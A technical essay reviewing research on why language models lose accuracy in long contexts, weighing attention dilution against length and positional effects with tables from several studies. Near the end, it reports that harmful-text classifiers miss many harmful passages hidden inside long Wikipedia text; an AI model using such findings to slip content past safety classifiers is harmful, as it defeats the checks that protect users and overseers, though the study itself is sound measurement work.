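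Liu found such a threshold in a simpler task, where models had to recall a four-digit code from a text. In every trial, Liu measured attention on the needed statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. When other statements in the same format filled the context, average attention fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. The logarithm of this attention explained 35–58% of the variance in the models' loss. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, so the correlation doesn't prove that the drop in attention caused the errors. But the results suggest that a convex attention curve can produce an accuracy curve with a flat start, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

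The factor of 340 is less certain than the measured margins, because Gao and colleagues averaged the scores in each passage before taking the exponential, whereas the softmax takes the exponential of each score and then adds them up. Suppose a passage has 99 tokens that score 0 and one that scores 8. Using the average score of 0.08 for every token gives a total of about 108, but the true total is 3,080. These errors would cancel in the margins if the scores were equally uneven in the needed passage and the distractors, but repeated filler and Wikipedia passages are unlikely to have the same spread of scores. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* avoids the problem by taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials, once for the right document and once for everything else. The sigmoid of the difference between the two is the exact attention weight on the right document.

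The choice of heads has a similar problem. At 128,000 tokens, some attention weights were too small for the computer to represent, so the heads were ranked by their average raw score on the needed passage. Adding a constant to all of a head's scores would raise its rank without changing where it attends. The large margins over filler show that the chosen heads distinguish the needed passage from the filler, but other heads may do more of the retrieval.

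The gap between the two margins also shrank, from 8.0 points when 1% of the passages were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. Gao and colleagues take this as further support, since the first hard passages would have the greatest advantage over filler. But filler adds so little to the denominator that its margin hardly matters once there are many hard passages. The smaller gap means that later hard passages do less harm only if the hard margin grew, and the gap alone doesn't show whether it did.

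### Lowering the temperature

Gao and colleagues sharpened Llama-3.1-8B's attention by dividing its scores by a temperature of 0.9. Accuracy fell at every share of hard passages, although sharpening should help because the needed passage outscores the hard ones on average. They explain that the model was trained with a temperature of 1, so changing it later disrupts the rest of the computation even if the retrieval heads attend better. They cite *Learning to Focus* (2025), which sets or learns the temperature during training and reports large gains on long contexts.

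The expected benefit was also small. With the margins above, a temperature of 0.9 raises the predicted weight only from 0.10 to 0.13 when 10% of passages are hard. A modest disruption in other heads could easily outweigh this gain. Some hard tokens may also score higher than the answer's tokens, even though their passages score lower on average, and sharpening would then give the distractors more weight.

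A better test would sharpen only the heads that matter. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, did this with 15 models on the N-back task, where a model reads a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Performance was measured by d′, which is zero at chance and rises as a model gets better at telling matches from non-matches. Lowering the temperature of the three most important heads to 0.67 raised d′ by a median of only 0.05, and raising the temperature to 2 lowered d′ by 0.32. When Gong changed every head at once, a temperature above 1 worked best in 19 of 30 cases and one below 1 in only two. These results support the view that trained heads are already close to their best temperature.

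Gong got a much larger improvement, a median of 0.60, by removing half the information about which letter each distractor was. On most matches that the models missed, the important heads had attended to the right letter at least as much as to its neighbours. Gong concludes that the models find the right item but mix its content with that of other items. However, the removal doesn't isolate this mixing, because it changes the residual stream, from which later layers compute keys as well as values. It may therefore also stop distractors from attracting attention. N-back sequences are also short, so dilution has less chance to matter than at 128,000 tokens.

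Changing the attention of a model trained at a temperature of 1 can work without retraining if the change is more selective than lowering the temperature. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval heads to pick out relevant tokens at each step, then adds a constant to those tokens' scores in every head. This multiplies their exponentials by the same factor, so the ratios among the chosen tokens stay the same, whereas a lower temperature changes nearly every ratio. The method improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-context benchmarks by up to a relative 25% at 128,000 tokens.

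Ye and colleagues also measured attention while Qwen3-8B followed a path through a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy at each step fell from over 90% to about 20%, and the retrieval heads' attention on the right connection fell sharply. At most steps, the right connection still ranked in the top 5%. They describe the signal as diluted, but wrong connections that ranked above the right one could account for some of the errors. In a list of 1,000 connections, a connection in the top 5% could still rank below up to 49 others.

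### Removing hard passages or random ones

If hard passages make up nearly all of the denominator, removing them should help far more than removing other text. Gao and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by shortening contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. In one test, the context started with 80% hard passages and 20% random ones, and they removed only hard passages. In the other, it started with 20% hard passages and 80% random ones, and they removed only random passages.

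Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard passages worked clearly better only in the last step, when the first test had almost no hard passages left and the second had almost only hard passages. The paper concludes that partial filtering helps mainly by making the context shorter.

This result is hard to reconcile with the factor of 340. The second test had about 26,000 tokens of hard text at every step. If random passages added almost nothing to the denominator, removing them should have had almost no effect.

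But the researchers measured that factor for easy filler, and random passages seem to compete much more than filler does. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.0% of Natural Questions correctly with only filler, 44.5% with only random passages and 32.5% with only hard ones. Compared with filler, random passages lowered its accuracy two thirds as much as hard passages did, while in Llama-3.1-8B they lowered it less than a fifth as much.

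Suppose a random token adds half as much to the denominator as a hard one. At 47,000 tokens, the distractors would then add as much as about 34,000 hard tokens in the first test and 37,000 in the second. At 27,000 tokens, the figures would be about 14,000 and 27,000. This would explain why the two tests gave similar results at 47,000 tokens but different results at 27,000.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, also found that replacing hard passages with random ones only partly restores accuracy. They gave small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. With 19 hard distractors, Phi-2's exact-match rate fell from 52.5% to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages that ranked far lower for the question raised it only to 30.5%. Either the four remaining hard passages were enough to cause most of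 the drop, or the replacements competed too. Repantis and colleagues didn't measure attention, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

Stronger competition from random passages can't explain the results of a third test by Gao and colleagues, which used easy filler. They shortened the context while keeping the share of hard passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the context got shorter, and the three curves largely overlapped, although by the formula the needed passage should get about a quarter as much attention with 80% hard passages as with 20%.

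For a more direct check, the next table uses their main accuracy tables to compare contexts with different amounts of hard text and other text, with accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Total tokens | Hard tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, rest filler | Llama-3.1-8B, rest random | Qwen2.5-7B, rest filler | Qwen2.5-7B, rest random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 102,000 | 64.1% | 63.4% | 30.8% | 28.3% |
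| 128,000 | 26,000 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 37.6% | 29.3% |
| 64,000 | 26,000 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 54.1% | 49.9% |
| 32,000 | 26,000 | 75.1% | 73.6% | 56.3% | 53.0% |

The last three rows have the same amount of hard text. If a filler token adds only 1/340 as much to the denominator as a token of hard text, accuracy should be almost the same in all three when the rest is filler. It is roughly the same at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, it drops by another 7 points in Llama and 17 in Qwen, although the only addition is 64,000 tokens of repeated sentences about grass and sky.

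The filler's own exponentials are too small to cause that drop if the measured margins are even roughly right. The margins could shrink in longer contexts, as they did in BlockSearch, where the right document's score fell as the corpus grew. The extra length could also do harm unrelated to competition for attention.

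## Separating the effect of length from the effect of competing statements

A longer context usually contains more text that competes for attention, so a drop in accuracy could come from the competition or from the length itself. Many people call this drop "context rot", a term popularised by the AI database company Chroma. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. It varied the amount of text around a fixed question and answer sentence, and concluded that input length was the main cause. But every added token also adds an exponential to the softmax denominator, so this test changes both the length and the number of competitors.

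Two later studies tried to separate them and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

### Hiding the filler from attention

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted filler between the evidence, which comes first, and the question. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming tasks (HumanEval) and VarSum, which gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

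Du and colleagues first used essays as filler. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues take the recitation as proof that the model can retrieve everything it needs, but they tested recitation in a separate run, so it doesn't rule out dilution. An attention head that copies a passage only has to find the next token at each step, and its queries differ from those the model uses to solve the problem.

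Next they replaced the essays with whitespace, and both models still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. Whitespace carries almost no meaning, but its tokens still receive attention scores. If 25,000 whitespace tokens each score 10 points below a needed token, they cut that token's weight from nearly 1 to 0.47.

Finally, they masked the filler so that no token could attend to it, and left the evidence and question at their original positions. This table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

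| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The smallest loss is 7.9 points, for Mistral-7B on HumanEval. Hidden tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so they can't have caused these losses by diluting the attention on the evidence.

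### What a hidden gap changes

Llama and Mistral use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. If all the hidden filler came before the evidence, the distances between the visible tokens would be the same as in the short prompt, and so would the answer (as long as the beginning-of-text marker moved with them). In the masking experiment, length can therefore do harm only by increasing the distance between the evidence and the question.

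Du and colleagues also put filler before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But this filler was visible whitespace, which can dilute attention. So this experiment removed the gap but kept the competition, the reverse of the other experiment.

A gap can change which token a head prefers. With rotary embeddings, the score of a key at distance $m$ from the query is a sum of waves,

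$$s(m) = \sum_n r_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \phi_n),$$

where the content of the two tokens sets the sizes $r_n$ and the starting angles $\phi_n$, and the speeds $\omega_n$ are fixed. Suppose the difference between the scores of two keys at the same distance is $1 + 2\cos m$. At distance 0, one key leads by 3 points. At distance 3, it trails by 0.98, and over all distances it trails about a third of the time.

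*RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) uses the term "semantic reversal" for a change in which of two keys scores higher when their distance from the query changes. In its illustration, a query for "country" scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. With Llama 3's settings, RoPE's fastest wave completes over 5,000 cycles in 32,768 tokens, and its slowest completes about a hundredth of one. As the distance grows, more of the waves in between move far from where they started. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the context grows, the chance that a key's advantage at one position becomes a disadvantage at another approaches one half.

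Masking the filler prevents it from diluting attention to the evidence, but the evidence can still lose attention because a change in distance can lower its scores relative to those of the question's own tokens. Measuring the evidence's attention weight with the filler masked would show whether this happens.

Wu and colleagues found some practical support for this account by rescaling the fast waves in two trained models without further training. Accuracy rose by up to 20 points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B, although these are the best results from many task settings. Rotary embeddings are unlikely to be the whole problem, since Bansal and colleagues found that disabling them made accuracy and attention on the needed text fall even faster with length.

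### Visible filler at the same distance

Liu compared two conditions with the same filler at the same positions, visible in one and hidden in the other, a comparison the masking experiment lacks. The evidence in Liu's code-recall task is a single statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Liu surrounded it with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements in the same format. The loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the right code's probability without filler to its probability with filler.

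Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only one tested with neutral text at 32,000 tokens.

| Text around the evidence | Median loss at 32,000 tokens | Right code's probability, relative to no filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 0.996 | 96–99% |
| Neutral, hidden | 1.20 | 0.30 | 48–54% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.009 | 11–21% |

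(The two neutral losses are for random numbers, and the neutral accuracies cover all three kinds of text. The range for competing statements covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.)

Hiding the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did not lower it. The drop comes from a long gap between the evidence and the question with no visible filler in it. Distance alone doesn't cause the drop, because visible filler puts the evidence just as far from the question. Missing filler alone doesn't cause it either, because the short prompt has none and the model answers it almost perfectly. Liu points out that such gaps never occur in training. Semantic reversal can't fully explain the drop, since it depends on distance and should also lower accuracy when the filler is visible.

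Du and colleagues' results hint at the same problem. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with hidden filler but only 19.4 with the same amount of visible whitespace. If hiding the filler only removed competition, it shouldn't have made the model perform worse.

The evidence that visible filler is harmless is weaker than the evidence against masking. Three of the other models also did well with neutral text, but only up to about 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B already had a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens, though it still answered 91% of questions correctly. The damage from hidden filler also varies, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had a loss of only 0.1 to 0.4.

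### Two codes for the same river

Some of Liu's competing statements contradict the evidence as well as drawing attention away from it. Liu picked their subjects at random from 51 nouns, so some gave a different code for the same river. A context of 32,768 tokens had about 50 of these contradictory statements on average. As with Ghaffari and colleagues' decoy codes, a model could attend to every statement perfectly and still have no way to choose between the codes.

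The middle column gives the mean loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, and the last column gives the loss of a model that divides its probability equally among all the codes for the river.

| Rival codes | Measured loss | Loss from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

The measured losses are nearly twice as large as the equal split predicts. The excess isn't necessarily due to lost attention, because a model that picks one code arbitrarily and gives it too much probability would also do worse than an equal split. With one rival, suppose the model gives 93% of its probability to one code and 7% to the other, and favours the right one half the time. Its average loss is then 1.37, which matches the measured value.

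This affects how to interpret Liu's correlation between attention and loss, which accounts for 35–58% of the variance. When a model settles on a rival code, its retrieval heads presumably attend more to the rival and less to the evidence. Attention would then predict the loss well even if an ambiguous question caused that loss.

Without a rival code, accuracy was 97–100%, and attention on the evidence explained only 2–10% of the variance, partly because there was little loss left to explain. But the number of statements that shared only the evidence's format, such as codes for other nouns, also had hardly any effect, explaining at most 0.3% of the variance. So the experiment mainly shows that contradictions hurt performance. It can't show whether thousands of near-matches that don't contradict the evidence would also hurt it, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least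 one rival code.

Other experiments are better evidence for competition between statements that don't contradict each other. Gao et al. and Repantis et al. each removed distractors that contained the answer and still found that the remaining hard distractors lowered accuracy. Chroma asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate and added similar sentences about, for example, a college professor. Although a careful reader can tell these sentences apart, one distractor reduced performance and four reduced it further.

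Liu also reports that the logarithm of the length explains only 2–8% of the variance in loss. This figure may understate the effect of length, because all 126,473 trials in the analysis used contexts of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and a predictor that varies only fourfold is unlikely to explain much. In two models tested from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, again a fourfold range, attention explained 32–33% of the variance and length 2–3%. In SmolLM2, tested up to 8,000 tokens, attention explained 45% and length 18%. Visible neutral text had almost no effect on performance, which is more direct evidence that length does little harm in this task.

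### Reasoning tasks and larger models

Looking up a code takes much less work than solving the problems Du and colleagues used. Liu repeated their masking experiment on MMLU with two other models, and accuracy fell by 11–18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu also tried visible filler on MMLU, but only with Qwen2.5-1.5B and up to 4,096 tokens:

| Filler, 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
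| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Hidden text again lowered scores slightly more than visible text did. Whitespace lowered the score by 23 points, although it had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. That makes whitespace a poor stand-in for neutral text, perhaps because long runs are rare in training. It also means some kinds of extra length hurt reasoning even when the added text has no content. Without results for visible neutral text at 30,000 tokens, Liu can't determine how much of Du and colleagues' loss on MMLU comes from the gap.

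Larger models seem to suffer less. Du and colleagues put 30,000 whitespace tokens into prompts for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, and most scores fell by 7 points or less. Gemini's score on GSM8K rose by 6.2. The exception was Claude on MMLU, which lost 67.6 points. (Claude's results for VarSum and HumanEval are identical at every length, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

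*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested newer models on BABILong with up to 32,000 tokens. It cut each prompt to as little as a quarter of its length by removing background text and keeping every sentence with a relevant fact. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 73%, and GPT-5.5 went from 93% to 95%, not a significant change. Cutting text reduces both length and competition, so the test can't separate their effects. But neither seems to lower the two strongest models' scores much at these lengths, so most of Opus's remaining errors must have another cause.

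### Changing the attention and leaving the text alone

A more decisive experiment would change the evidence's attention weight and nothing else. One would take problems that a model solves in a short prompt but fails in a long one, with only one right answer in the text. In the short prompt, one would record how much weight each important head gives the evidence. In the long prompt, one would add a constant to the scores of the evidence tokens until their total weight matches. To raise that total from $a$ to $a'$, the constant is

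$$c = \ln\frac{a'}{1-a'} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Raising the evidence's attention weight in the long prompt from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, requires adding 1.79 to its score before the softmax. The words, positions and filler stay the same. If accuracy recovers, the lost attention caused the errors; otherwise, the length does harm in some other way. The reverse test would lower the evidence's weight in the short prompt to its long-prompt value.

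Restoring the scores is a different test from restoring the weights. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes copying the scores from a run on a clean maths problem into a run on the same problem with corrupted words. If corruption splits a token into $K$ fragments, each fragment gets the original score minus $\ln K$, so that the fragments' exponentials add up to the original token's. In a long context, copying the evidence's scores would undo any fall in those scores, like the one in BlockSearch, but the filler would still enlarge the denominator. Restoring the weights corrects for both, so comparing the two tests would show how much of the damage comes from lower scores and how much from the larger denominator.

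Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, come closest to the deciding experiment. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and chose the 20 of the model's 672 heads that attended most to that document. In those heads, they replaced the document's total weight $\pi$ with $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled the other weights to keep the sum at 1. The document's weight rises when $\tau$ is below 1 and falls when $\tau$ is above 1.

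| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 20 documents, attention unchanged | 59.0% |
| Weight on the right document raised ($\tau = 0.1$) | 91.6% |
| Weight on the right document lowered | 32.0% |
| Only the right document in the prompt | 84.7% |
| Only the 19 other documents in the prompt | 27.6% |

This is good causal evidence that attention on the right document affects the answer. Raising the attention weight on that document in up to 20 randomly chosen heads instead improved accuracy by less than 0.3%.

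However, the strongest version of the intervention does more than restore attention, because accuracy ended up higher than with the right document alone. The head that attended most to that document gave it an average weight of 0.21 among 20 documents and 0.56 when it was alone. Setting $\tau$ to 0.1 raises the 0.21 to about 0.86. At that strength, the intervention also shows the model which document contains the answer, information the researchers took from their labels. Restoring the weight to 0.56 would take a $\tau$ of about 0.38. Accuracy also improved with values of 0.3 and 0.6, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on raising the weight above 0.56.

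Zhu and colleagues also found a sign of outranking. When the model answered correctly, this head gave the right document 0.29 of its attention and the most-attended wrong document 0.13. When the model failed a question it could answer from the right document alone, the figures were 0.11 and 0.20. In these failures, a single wrong document tended to draw more attention than the right one, which wouldn't happen if the attention had spread evenly.

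Twenty documents make a fairly short context. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tried a similar intervention at 8,000 to 32,000 words, using six classifiers that flag harmful text. The classifiers caught 47.8% of harmful passages hidden in Wikipedia text. Masking the Wikipedia text from attention raised this to 70.2%, so masking filler doesn't always hurt.

They then multiplied the weight on the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that picked it out most reliably, and rescaled each head's weights to add up to one. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to random heads had no such effect. Even the largest gain was less than a third of what hiding the filler achieved, although a factor of 8 turns a weight of 0.10 into 0.47. But the intervention changed only the weights at the last token of the prompt. Attention to the passage was still diluted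 at earlier tokens and in the other 95% of heads, so the small gain doesn't show that lost attention is a minor cause.

Extra attention helps only if it goes to tokens that contain something the model needs. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Those tokens received 16–24% more attention, but the four models predicted text no better overall. Since these weren't evidence tokens, we can learn little from the result about restoring attention to an answer.

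The LongGuard study also has a control for length that doesn't leave a gap. Chen and colleagues filled the whole context with copies of the harmful passage instead of surrounding it with Wikipedia text, so no harmless text competed with it. As the context grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average detection across their full set of classifiers fell from 85% to 68% with the copies and from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text. The drop with copies was about a third as large, which suggests that length has its own effect here. But text that repeats a passage hundreds of times is also unlike normal text, so this control changes more than the length.
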